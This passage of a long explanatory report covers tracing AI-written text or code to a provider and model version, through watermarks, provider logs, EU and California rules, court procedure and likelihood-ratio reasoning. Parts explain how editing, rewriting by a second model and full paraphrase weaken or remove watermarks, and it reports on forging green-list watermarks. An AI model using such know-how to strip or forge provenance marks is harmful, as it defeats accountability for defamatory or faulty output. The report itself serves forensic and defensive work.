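| 10% | 3.5 | 0.6 | Only A detected |
| 25% | 1.4 | 1.5 | Neither detected |
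| 50% | 0.2 | 3.0 | Only B detected |

An article written entirely by two watermarked models, one drafting and the other rewriting, can test negative for both watermarks. If the second model rewrites more of the draft, the test detects its watermark but not the first model's. The first model's style may still be recognisable, so a style classifier can correctly identify the first model while a watermark test correctly identifies the second. The investigator also has to test for each provider's watermark separately.

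If A and B are two versions from one provider and share a key, their marks add up instead. With 25% of the tokens changed, about 24% of the positions keep A's mark and 25% have B's, which gives a combined *z* of about 2.9. The detector would usually report the provider's watermark, but the result would not identify either version. With a separate key for each version, the scores would again be 1.4 and 1.5, too low to identify either version reliably.

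Even a single model can leave several patterns in one article. Mistral's watermark uses one of several hidden sets of keys for each request. If a writer assembles an article from three replies, each set may appear in only a third of the text and be harder to detect than one set used throughout.

A watermark can also pass from one model to another through training. Sander and colleagues trained a smaller model on watermarked text from a 14-billion-parameter model and found a trace of the watermark in the smaller model's predictions. Such a trace is unlikely to explain a positive result on a single article, because the test fed the smaller model its own training texts and combined evidence across 1.4 to 2.2 million tokens.

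### Limits on any watermark

Better detectors can recover some of the signal that editing weakens. Sander and colleagues used a language model to estimate how much freedom the original model had in choosing each token, then gave more weight to tokens where it had more. On their test texts, estimates from the model that wrote the text lowered the median *p*-value, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance, from about 10⁻⁴·⁸ to 10⁻⁸·². Estimates from a much smaller model lowered it to about 10⁻⁶·².

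How far such improvements could go for textGrain depends on the detection limit that Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved, which also covers edited text. They assume that each position keeps its mark with probability *ρ*, and that elsewhere the words have no connection with the key. Let *δ* (delta) be the chance of a token other than the most likely one, which they take to be similar throughout the text. With textGrain's basic settings, no test can reliably detect the mark in a very long text of *n* tokens if

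*ρ* × *δ* is far below 1/√*n*

For Aaronson's scheme, the corresponding limit is *ρ*² × *δ* far below 1/*n*. For a text of 10,000 tokens with a *δ* of 10%, the limits are at about *ρ* = 10% for textGrain and 3% for Aaronson's scheme. These figures are again rough, but they show that textGrain trades some resistance to editing for more varied answers.

The theorem assumes that the surviving marks are scattered at random. When a person pastes one block of AI text into a report, the marks are clustered, which a search such as TextSeal's can use. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also show that when editing removes a fixed share of the marks, the rate at which OpenAI's published detector misses watermarks falls more slowly with text length than it could. They propose a detector that achieves the fastest possible decline without needing the model's probabilities or the amount of editing, so it could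 find some edited texts that the published detector misses.

More broadly, rewriting a text from its meaning alone removes any watermark that exists only in the wording. A writer who read the original, put it away and used only its meaning would produce the same range of new texts from a marked original as from an unmarked one with the same meaning. No detector could tell which original the writer had read, however long the new text was.

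This argument assumes that the rewriter keeps none of the original phrasing. Most people and models keep some, so long paraphrases can still test positive. A provider could also put the mark in a text's meaning or organisation instead of its individual words. Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, told 樊 that this was one of two directions for future work. Sander and colleagues agree that such "semantic" watermarks are more robust, but left them out of their comparison because measuring meaning requires an extra model, which makes these watermarks harder to deploy. Semantic watermarks would not fully solve the problem, since a rewriter can also change a text's organisation and content.

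Some researchers prove that their watermarks are robust. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, by Christ, Gunn and colleagues, presents what it calls the first watermarking scheme for models whose weights anyone can read. Such proofs do not contradict the argument about a complete rewrite, because each covers only the changes its assumptions allow.

A general description of a watermark as robust is of little use to an investigator. The European Commission (2026) defines the robustness of a marking technique as its maturity together with its resilience to editing, and a mature technique could still be easy to disrupt. The investigator needs a detection rate measured on outputs about as long as the artifact and edited in the way it probably was.

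### When no single version produced the text

All these methods assume that there is a source to find. For text that several models and people have worked on, "the version that produced it" may have no single answer. Consider an invented sentence in a local news article:

| Who worked on it | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|
| Model A drafts the article | "The council is reviewing its contract with Smith's firm." |
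| Model B rewrites it in the house style | "The council is investigating Smith's firm over its contract." |
| A human editor shortens it | "Smith is under investigation for fraud." |

Most of the facts in the finished article came from model A, and most of the words came from model B. The editor added the accusation of fraud, but might not have done so if B's output had kept the word "reviewing". A perfect watermark test would correctly identify B as the source of most of the article's wording, but this would be misleading about the sentence that harmed Smith.

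The harmful change can be too small to change a test's result. If an editor deletes the word "not" from a 400-token AI-written article, the deletion changes the scores of about four other tokens, and the average *z* falls from 6.0 to about 5.9. The article now makes the opposite claim, but a detector finds the model's watermark as easily as before. Li told 樊 that current watermarks reflect only the statistical relation between the words and the key, not how important an idea is to the text, and that this is also why they can't be used to distinguish text an AI wrote from text it polished.

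Regulators have also had trouble separating AI-generated from AI-assisted content. According to *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, the first draft of the EU's code tried to define the difference. The second draft dropped the definition and instead set requirements for how labels are designed and placed. CEPA reports that the EU's labelling rules also exempt content that has had genuine human review or editorial control. An article that models drafted and a person carefully edited may therefore reach its readers without a label, and the technical tests also handle this kind of article worst.

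Software has the same problem when one model plans a change, another writes the code and a third fixes errors found in testing. If the plan left out a password check, the model that wrote the login file may have followed its instructions exactly. The commit would correctly list that model as the code's author, even though the flaw came from the plan.

In such cases, it is more useful to ask at which step the harmful claim or flaw first appeared. Answering that requires the intermediate drafts, the prompts and the order in which people and models made changes. A finished article normally contains none of these, and a project's Git history contains only the versions that someone chose to commit.

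## Detectors and logs that only providers hold

An investigator who cannot identify the version from the text or program itself can ask the provider for a watermark test or a search of its records. The test may link a passage to the provider but, as far as Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed, does not identify the version. The records could identify the exact version if the provider still has them. Some outsiders can now get the watermark test, but access to the records usually requires a court order or the voluntary cooperation of the provider or the user.

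### Who can test a text

| Provider | Who can test text | Who can check other files |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some business customers | Anyone, for signed credentials |
| OpenAI | Researchers and expert organisations that it approves | Anyone, for images and audio |
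| Google | Nobody, through its public website | Anyone who signs in, for images, video and audio |

Anthropic offers its text detector as a private preview and takes access requests through an online form. It gives access to business customers that need to check their own Claude outputs to meet their legal duties, and plans to expand access over time.

OpenAI began taking applications for access to its watermark detector on 5 October 2026 and decides them case by case. Rijo reports that the company is keeping the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Approved researchers cannot use the detector to find out what the user asked the model for.

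Google opened its detection website to everyone in October, but the site does not accept text. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it accepts 20 image, video and audio formats and looks for the SynthID watermark in media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) adds that support for Apple is coming. Uploading a screenshot of an article by Gemini would not help, because the site looks for a watermark in the pixels, not the words.

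A person defamed in an article and their lawyer are not on Anthropic's list, so they would probably have to persuade a journalist, fact-checker or researcher with access to run the test for them.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary EU code drawn up with the European Commission's backing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Under the Code, providers may reserve text-watermark tests for verified experts with a legitimate need, because the results can mislead. They may do so only until more reliable detectors become standard. The Code gives media, researchers and civil society groups as examples of such experts. The list is not exhaustive, so a provider could also admit a lawyer or a court's expert, though it does not have to.

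Whoever runs the test should download the result. Under the Code, a provider must delete the submitted text as soon as the test ends, but on request it must supply a digitally signed result with a hash of the text, an identifier for the detector and the time. Another expert can then confirm exactly which text the provider tested. The signed file does not have to include the false positive rate, so the investigator should ask for that separately.

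The Code also sets rules so that old text can still be tested. A provider that replaces its detector must ensure the new one still detects earlier marks. A provider that stops offering its own detector without replacing it, for instance because it goes out of business, must give the detector to the authorities.

### What the provider's records could show

A request log could record when a user sent a prompt, which model name they chose, which weights generated the reply, and the full text of the prompt and reply. A deployment history would record which weights, system prompt and router the company was running at a given time. An investigator may need both, because a log entry from April 2025 that gives only the name GPT-4o does not show which weights generated the reply.

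The deployment history is the easier of the two to request because it mostly describes the company's own systems. OpenAI could say which GPT-4o weights it was serving at a given hour without opening anyone's chats.

A third party should therefore put separate questions to the provider:

- Which weights did this model name refer to on this date, and did all users get the same ones?
- Which system prompt, router and sampling settings were in use?
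- Does any stored reply from before the publication date contain this passage?
- If so, which version produced it, and did the passage already appear in the user's prompt?

A provider could answer all of these without naming the user or handing over the conversation. It might accept such a request more readily than a demand for the whole log, and the answers would be enough to establish the version.

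### Matching an artifact against stored outputs

The provider has to find the right reply among a very large number of stored ones. Claude's watermark doesn't identify a user or a chat, so Anthropic would have to search for the text's wording.

Comparing a hash of the artifact with a hash of each reply would fail as soon as someone changed a comma. A more tolerant search could work like this:

1. The provider splits each stored reply into overlapping runs of eight words and saves a hash of every run, along with the time and the model version.
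2. It splits the artifact in the same way and looks up each run.
3. It ranks the stored replies by how many of the artifact's runs they contain.

A 40-word quotation has 33 overlapping runs of eight words, and an exact copy would match on all of them. If an editor changed the twentieth word, the eight runs that include it would no longer match, but the other 25 still would. Changing every eighth word would break all 33. For paraphrased or translated text, the provider could search by meaning instead, but this would also bring up replies to other users who had asked about the same subject.

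This kind of search could succeed on a quotation too short for watermark tests or style classifiers, though a very short passage may match by accident. Suppose a million users make roughly the same request, each reply has one chance to include a certain sentence, and the model gives each of the sentence's tokens a probability of one half. If the sentence is 20 tokens long, about one reply would contain it on average (10⁶ × 2⁻²⁰). If it is 40 tokens long, the chance that any reply would contain it is about one in a million.

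Even an exact match does not prove that the model wrote the passage. A reader may have pasted the published article into a chatbot and asked for a corrected copy, so that the reply repeats the article. This can be ruled out if the reply came before publication. But the author may have pasted in their own draft before publishing it, and only the prompt would show that.

The Code lets providers log outputs, or store condensed "fingerprints" of them, as an optional extra way to recognise their own content. It limits this logging to outputs and creates no general commitment to keep prompts. A log limited to outputs could show which version returned the passage, if the provider stored the version with it, but not whether the passage's accusation came from the model or the user.

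*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the Commission, also treats logging as a possible supplement to watermarks and metadata for general-purpose chatbots. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out that logging or fingerprinting requires a registry database. A large company could probably manage the storage. A service that gave a billion replies a day, averaging 2,000 characters each, would add about two terabytes of plain text daily, not counting the index. It is harder to justify keeping a searchable copy of people's conversations with a chatbot.

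### Retention and privacy

A provider can search only the records it still has. In 2025, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for API traffic for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. It kept ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them, then normally erased them within 30 days. In August 2025, Anthropic extended retention to five years for consumers who let it train models on their chats and kept its 30-day period for those who did not. Companies revise these periods, so an investigator needs the policy that applied when the model produced the text or program.

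With a 30-day limit, someone who discovers a defamatory article six weeks after publication may be too late. It is best to ask the provider, the publisher and the user to preserve their records immediately, before working out which model was responsible. Ars Technica acknowledged its false quotations two days after publishing them, so Shambaugh could have made this request in time.

Longer retention would help people in his position, but it would expose everyone else's conversations to leaks, employees and legal demands. The prompt behind a harmful article might contain a journalist's notes from a confidential source. The Code therefore requires any logging to respect the protection of sources and providers to delete the logs once they have served their purpose.

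The Code also gives users control over what a provider logs and how long it keeps the data. This makes sense for the many users who have harmed nobody. In a dispute, though, the person who published the false accusation may be able to have the evidence deleted.

These objections have shaped the rules. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the Code's first draft required logging or fingerprinting "where necessary", while the final version made both optional. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, objected that the second draft addressed privacy for watermarks and logging but not for signed metadata. Under the final text, providers are to leave sensitive information out of the extra details they add to metadata. If such information is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, the Code encourages providers to store it in a separate field.

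A model version rarely identifies a particular user, so a provider could delete each conversation and keep only a hash of each output, with the model version and time. The hashes would still need protection, because someone with access to them could test whether a guessed sentence appeared in the log. Without the prompt, the record could help establish the version but not whether a false claim came from the user or the model.

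Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people in the EU who are named in an output also have a right to ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, which could include a stored reply that makes claims about them. The right is limited where disclosure would harm others, and the user who wrote the prompt has privacy rights too. The provider might not be able to find the reply without its exact wording, so the request should quote the passage.

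### Outputs that another company holds

The model's developer may never have had a copy of the output. When a business uses Claude through another company's cloud service, the cloud company, the customer or both may hold the records. Text from supported models still has Anthropic's watermark, so a test could detect it even if Anthropic had no log of the reply.

Signed credentials cover less of this output. Anthropic adds them when Claude creates a file, so they exist only where a platform offers Claude's file-generation features. If a business received plain text through a cloud service and turned it into a PDF with its own software, the PDF would not have a Claude credential.

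In the earlier example, a shop's chatbot promised a customer a refund. The shop probably has the conversation, linked to the customer's order. The cloud company may know which model the shop's software called and when, and the developer knows which weights that model's identifier refers to. If the software reached the model through a gateway that chooses among several providers, the gateway's records may be the only ones that show which model answered.

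The customer should begin with the shop, since it can find the conversation by name and date. The developer would see at most a request from a business account, and might have no way to connect it with the customer. The customer could ask the shop for the request's identifier, if the shop's software saved it. The cloud company or developer can use the identifier to look up that single entry without searching everyone's text.

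### What the rules require

No rule in the table requires a provider to make the version of a model identifiable from its text.

| Rule | Does it cover text? | Must the mark name the version? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Yes | No | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with watermarks for text over 200 tokens | No, but signed metadata may include it | Voluntary, published in June 2026 |
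| California AI Transparency Act | No | Yes, for images, video and audio | 2 August 2026 |

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. A single watermark for all of a company's models can meet that requirement. The article exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, but Puccetti notes that the Act does not define assistance.

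The marking deadline for older systems affects how an investigator interprets a missing mark. Freshfields explains that the Digital Omnibus amendments gave systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 four extra months to comply. A chatbot released before that date could therefore lawfully produce an unmarked article in October. The extension is less likely to explain an unmarked article from an established chatbot now that the transition has ended, on 2 December, although editing and short length can still hide a mark.

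The Code offers providers a recognised way to show that they comply with Article 50. On 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and DeepSeek were not listed. A company that has not signed must still follow the law, but an investigator cannot hold it to the Code's more detailed promises about access to detectors.

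For files such as PDFs and Word documents, signatories must add signed metadata that records whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The Code encourages them to include the name of the AI system, the company and the time. They "may also include the underlying AI model identifier and version number", but the Code uses "may" for options that providers are free to ignore, so this is weaker than "encouraged".

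The Code requires detection results to include any additional information in the metadata or the watermark, so a provider's detector has to report the model version if the provider includes it there. This would also apply to a version code in the choice of words, if a provider introduced one. Providers can choose whether to add such a code, and Puccetti considers techniques that encode longer messages to be outside the scope of Article 50 because they do more than show that a text is AI-generated.

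Making the version mandatory would be a small change for signed files, since the Code already has a place for it, but a larger one for plain text, which cannot carry metadata. Providers may also resist further requirements. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) warns that more regulatory complexity could hurt Europe's competitiveness and that overlapping labels could confuse the public. The concern about labels applies less to a version number that only a detector displays.

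Regulators can obtain more from providers than private investigators can. On a reasoned request, signatories must give market surveillance authorities, which enforce the AI Act, their compliance documentation and access to their marking and detection systems. A person who suspects that a provider failed to mark a harmful text could complain to such an authority, but may not see what it learns, because it must protect trade secrets and confidential information. The authority also has to check only whether the provider followed the marking rules, which does not require identifying the version that wrote a particular text.

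### Detection across providers

At present, an investigator who does not know which company's model was involved has to apply to each provider separately. Puccetti judges marking methods by five criteria:

- **effectiveness**, or how well a method distinguishes AI text from human text;
- **robustness**, which covers its maturity and resistance to editing;
- **reliability**, meaning consistent performance across uses and resistance to forgery;
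- **accessibility**, or how easily people can run a check and understand the result;
- **interoperability**, which means that one detection process can work whichever provider or technology is involved.

The study concludes that no single method meets all five criteria. No method can be interoperable unless the providers reach an agreement among themselves and with the authorities. The criteria don't include identifying the model version, so a method could fully meet all five and still show only that a text came from some AI model.

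One of Puccetti's proposals is a central verifier run by a trusted authority. A user would submit a text once, and the verifier would check it for valid signed metadata. If it found none, it would send the text to every participating provider's detector. In a less demanding variant, several trusted organisations would run such services, and providers would need to adopt fewer common standards.

Checking a text with many detectors increases the risk of a false match, just as testing many version keys does. The verifier would have to set a stricter threshold for each provider, and would then miss more marked texts.

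The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a standard way to pass queries between detectors, join a shared detection service or find a comparable solution. They can also add a public "signpost", a mark anyone can read that shows which provider's detector to use. The investigator would then need to run only one detector, which avoids most of the false matches added by running several.

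With any of these arrangements, a defamed person would not have to guess whether to approach Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. But the result would identify only the provider, so the investigator would still have to ask that provider for the model version.

### California's rule on the version

California has gone further than the EU in requiring providers to name the version, but not for text. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must place a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier. AB 853, a 2025 amendment, moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

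The companies must also offer the public a free tool that checks such media and reports any provenance data it finds, except personal data. A person harmed by a false article with an AI-generated photograph might therefore learn which system made the photograph but still be unable to trace the text. The photograph would be poor evidence about the text, since the author could have used a different model for each.

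The law refers to the version of the "system". As with C2PA credentials, that version may not identify one fixed set of weights. If it doesn't, the time and the unique identifier could be more useful than the version number, provided the company kept a deployment history to compare them with.

### Court orders

When the provider refuses to help, the injured person may need a court to order disclosure. In the United States, parties to a lawsuit can demand relevant records from each other and can subpoena outsiders. For example, a person defamed by an anonymous website might sue its unknown operator, then ask the court for permission to seek the operator's identity and records from companies whose services the site used.

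In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. In November she ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. A sample that large can show how often a chatbot reproduces news articles, but it would probably not include the one conversation needed to trace a particular false quotation. A preservation order also cannot recover records that the provider has already erased.

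The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for some people to obtain evidence. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a compensation claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

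Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write an update for a heating app, and a fault in the update causes a fire in someone's home. The owner could sue the company and ask for its commit history, the agent's session logs and the test results, which might show which model version wrote the faulty code. But the duty to disclose falls on the defendant, and the model's provider might not be a defendant. If the company used the model only to write the code, a court might see the model as a tool rather than a component of the app.

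The Directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, with exclusions for property and data in professional use. It does not cover purely financial losses or damage to reputation. A person misquoted in an article would therefore have to rely on national defamation law and ordinary court procedure to get the logs.

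## Weighing the evidence and the risk of a false attribution

If a watermark test wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, a positive result can have much more than a 1% chance of being wrong, because that chance also depends on how likely the text was to contain the watermark before the test. Forensic scientists therefore separate the strength of a result from the odds before the test.

### From a test result to a probability

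Prior odds express how likely a claim is before the test, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the two gives the new odds:

odds after the test = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an article has a 10% chance of containing a provider's watermark, and the test detects 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 80, which raises the odds that the article is marked from 1:9 to 80:9, a probability of about 90%. Equivalently, among 1,000 such articles, 100 have the watermark and 80 of those test positive, as do 9 of the 900 without it, so 80 of the 89 positive results are correct.

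Suppose editing has cut the detection rate to 17%, as replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms did for textGrain. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 17 and raises the probability from 10% to about 65%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.84 (83% divided by 99%) and lowers the probability only to about 8.5%.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

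| Before the test | Positive, unedited text | Positive, edited text | Negative, unedited text | Negative, edited text |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 45% | 15% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 65% | 2% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 99% | 94% | 17% | 46% |

The top row is typical of mass screening, where most texts have no watermark and false alarms can outnumber correct results. Washington State University (2026) raised a similar problem in a memo on cancelling Turnitin's AI detector, which judges writing without looking for a watermark. The university ran 148,547 assessments through the detector in autumn 2024, so even a 1% error rate could mean about 1,485 false accusations. A third of its hearings on alleged AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had no evidence besides the detector.

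These figures apply to whether a text has the watermark, which is a narrower question than whether it came from the provider. If half of the provider's output is watermarked and there is initially a 10% chance that its model was involved, a positive result raises that chance to about 82%. A negative result on unedited text lowers it from 10% to only about 6%.

A verdict of "detected" also doesn't show how strong the result was. In the earlier green-list example, a 200-token text needs 117 green tokens to test positive. A count of exactly 117 is three times as probable with the watermark as without it, while a count of 130 is about 9,300 times as probable. If the prior probability that the text is watermarked is 10%, a count of 117 raises it to 25% and a count of 130 raises it to 99.9%. The investigator should therefore ask the provider for the score as well as the verdict.

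In court, the judge or jury sets the prior odds, because they have heard the rest of the evidence. Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* that an expert who directly states who wrote a text goes beyond the expert's role. The expert should report the likelihood ratio and leave the conclusion to the court.

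### Choosing among a provider's versions

A watermark shared by all of a provider's models raises the probability of each version by the same factor, so investigators need other evidence to choose among them. For example, a provider might have three versions, A, B and C. The watermark test has a likelihood ratio of 80. An archived copy shows that the article was online a week before the provider released C. A style test that is right two times in three favours B over A.

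| Possible source | At first | Watermark detected | C excluded by date | Style test favours B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Version A | 4% | 36% | 44% | 29% |
| Version B | 4% | 36% | 44% | 58% |
| Version C | 2% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Anything else | 90% | 10% | 12% | 12% |

The provider's involvement is now 88% probable, but B is only twice as likely as A. This style test is about as accurate as the test by Modarres and colleagues was on the two DeepSeek releases. The calculation assumes that the test would pick A or B equally often for a text from elsewhere. Excluding C also makes an outside source slightly more likely, because it removes one way the provider could have been responsible.

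Dates can rule out a version because no other evidence can outweigh a probability of zero. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026, so the public version cannot have written an article that was already online on 20 September. Before relying on this, the investigator has to check that the disputed passage was in the article on that date, since publishers revise their pages. The investigator also has to check that nobody involved had early access, as some users did to the April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

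A withdrawal date is weaker evidence, because someone may publish a text months after a model produced it. The date in a code commit comes from the programmer's computer and can be wrong, so the time the hosting site received the commit is more reliable.

Rijo reports that API customers could first switch on the textGrain watermark on 5 October 2026. If an article from August 2026 tests positive, a false alarm is a much better explanation than that an OpenAI model wrote it, unless OpenAI was already testing the watermark on real users.

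### Why a classifier's confidence is not a probability

A style classifier may give a text a 95% probability of coming from version B. To check this figure, the investigator can collect many test texts that received about 95% and count how many came from B. If the share is only 80%, the classifier is overconfident. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

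Calibration corrects the scores. The usual method is logistic regression, which fits two numbers, *α* and *β*, to texts whose source is known:

ln(likelihood ratio) = *α* + *β* × score

In this example, the classifier learned from equal numbers of texts by A and B, so 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 and a score of ln 19. With *α* at zero and *β* at 0.47, the likelihood ratio becomes 4, which matches the 80% found in testing. If other evidence had given B a 10% chance, the result would raise that to about 31%, far below the classifier's 95%.

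The texts used for calibration should resemble the artifact in subject, length, language and editing. Barlow and colleagues point out that nobody has defined how close the match must be, so the expert has to choose and opposing experts can dispute the choice. Their work is on human authors, for whom comparable texts can be scarce. An expert examining a threatening letter, for example, may find few others to compare it with. Scarcity is less of a problem with a model that still runs, because investigators can use it to generate more texts.

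A second set of texts is then needed to check that the calibration worked. The standard measure, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, penalises confident mistakes heavily. A likelihood ratio of 100 receives a penalty of 0.014 if it points to the right source and 6.7 if it points to the wrong one. A method that always returned a likelihood ratio of 1, which provides no information, would have an average penalty of 1.

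Calibration takes time, so Barlow and colleagues tried correcting scores directly for length and repetition instead, both of which can make evidence look too strong. Across 15 collections of texts, the better of their two corrections beat ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests. Their approach would need less data, but the expert would still have to validate it on texts like those in the case.

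### Combining results that overlap

If two pieces of evidence are independent, an investigator can multiply their likelihood ratios. Two style classifiers that read the same text are rarely independent. Suppose each gives a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of version B. Multiplying them gives 100, which would raise a 10% probability to 92%. But if both classifiers detected the same trait, such as frequent short headings, the second result adds no evidence. The combined ratio is then still 10, which raises the probability to only 53%.

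The true value usually lies between these extremes. To estimate it, the investigator can use a method called fusion, which involves running both classifiers on many texts of known origin and fitting a weight for each score. The weights prevent double counting when the classifiers tend to agree, including when they are wrong. Ghatpande and colleagues fused five systems based on features of style with two based on language models, using pairs of blog posts by 2,287 Japanese authors. Their best combination had a cost of 0.325. Fusion strengthened the likelihood ratios that pointed to the right answer and weakened the misleading ones. The study tested human authors, so an investigator would have to repeat the exercise on model versions.

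A watermark score and a style score share less information, because the watermark depends on a secret key unrelated to the model's usual style. Heavy editing weakens both, though, so the investigator should use detection rates measured on edited text for both. Even together, two negative results on a heavily edited article are weak evidence that the model didn't produce it.

Records can also overlap. A project description that repeats a trailer naming Claude adds no evidence beyond the trailer itself, whereas a provider's request log would be separate evidence.

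### Leaving room for "none of these"

An investigator also has to give a prior probability to the possibility that the source is not among the candidates.

For example, versions A, B and C might each have a prior probability of 20%, leaving 40% for all other models and human authors. Suppose the artifact's style is four times as probable under A as under B or C. A closed-set classifier, which considers only these three versions, would give A a probability of 67%. But if the style is half as probable under the other sources as under A, the probabilities become 40% for A, 10% each for B and C, and 40% for "none of these".

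The calculation depends on how common the style is elsewhere, which Ghatpande and colleagues call its typicality. Estimating it requires samples from people and models outside the candidate list. These should include models that resemble the candidates, because a test of Claude's style would look far too convincing if nobody had tried it on Kimi-K2.6 or other models with a similar style. A test of whether an artifact is typical of a single model cannot produce a likelihood ratio by itself, because it measures how well the text fits that model but not how well it fits any other source.

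"Mixed" should also be a possible result. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human writing, AI writing from a short prompt, and AI writing that imitated a particular author. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes returned "Mixed", and Epoch counted only a clear "AI" result as a correct detection of AI text. Counting mixed results differently would have changed the error rates, so anyone who quotes a detector's error rates should also report how the testers counted them.

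### False credits and forged marks

Someone may also plant evidence to blame a particular company or to hide their own part in the harm. An unsigned trailer is the easiest evidence to plant, because anyone who makes a commit can type one. The share of false credits that Khosravani and Mockus found in ordinary projects is a poor guide to what someone with a motive would do.

Watermarks are harder to imitate, but researchers have done it. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev reported in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) imitating green-list watermarks without knowing the key, with an average success rate above 80%. That figure does not apply to textGrain or Claude's watermark, which use a different method of choosing words.

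The possibility of forgery limits how strong a positive result can be. About one in a billion unmarked 400-token texts would reach a *z*-score of 6 by chance. But if there is a 1% chance that someone planted the mark, the likelihood ratio cannot be much more than 100, however high the score. A prior of 10% would then rise to about 92% at most. The chance of forgery is hard to estimate, but it is rarely as low as one in a billion when someone stands to gain from blaming the provider.

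Providers have several defences:

- They can restrict access to the detector, so that a forger cannot check whether an imitation works. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this.
- They can use several keys, as Mistral does, which makes the pattern harder to learn.
- They can look for differences between real and imitated marks. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues reported in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2025) that the imitations they studied left statistical traces.
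- They can build a digital signature into the choice of words. Fairoze, Garg and Jha designed a watermark that anyone can check with a public key but that only the holder of a private key can create.

A signature also addresses a simpler kind of false attribution, in which someone changes a few words of a model's real answer to make it defamatory. An ordinary watermark survives such a small edit, but a signature no longer verifies once the signed words change. This protects the provider from blame for the altered version, but it also means that innocent edits can remove the mark more easily. No watermark can fully avoid both problems, because a harmful edit may be no larger than a harmless one.

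The best check on a suspicious mark is the provider's record of its outputs. If the record holds the original reply, a comparison will show what someone changed. A missing reply is weaker evidence of forgery, since the provider may have deleted it.

### Error rates and validation in court

In US federal courts, an expert may testify about a test only if the party calling the expert shows that the method is reliable and that the expert applied it reliably to the facts. Judges often ask about the method's known error rate. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents law professor Jeffrey Bellin's argument that these rules already cover experts who use AI tools, but that no rule squarely prevents a non-expert witness, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

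A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same standards to AI output offered without an expert. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which advises the federal courts, decided not to move forward with it yet. The committee's revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced its output. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

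The notes to the draft are still a useful guide to the questions a judge might ask about an attribution test:

| Question | Watermark test | Style classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone validated it in similar circumstances? | OpenAI has published some rates by length and editing; Anthropic had published none by August 2026 | Mostly on complete, unedited answers from known candidates |
| Have independent bodies evaluated it? | Only those with access to the detector could | Anyone can if the developer releases the program and data |
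| Can the other side repeat the test? | Only with the provider's cooperation | Yes, if the expert keeps the samples and settings |

ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a law firm's guide, argues that nobody outside the provider can independently confirm a watermark result and that it is unsettled how much weight courts should give one. An expert with access to the detector could answer part of this objection by submitting human-written texts similar to the artifact. If none of 300 such texts tests positive, the false positive rate for that kind of text is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce at least one false positive about 95% of the time.

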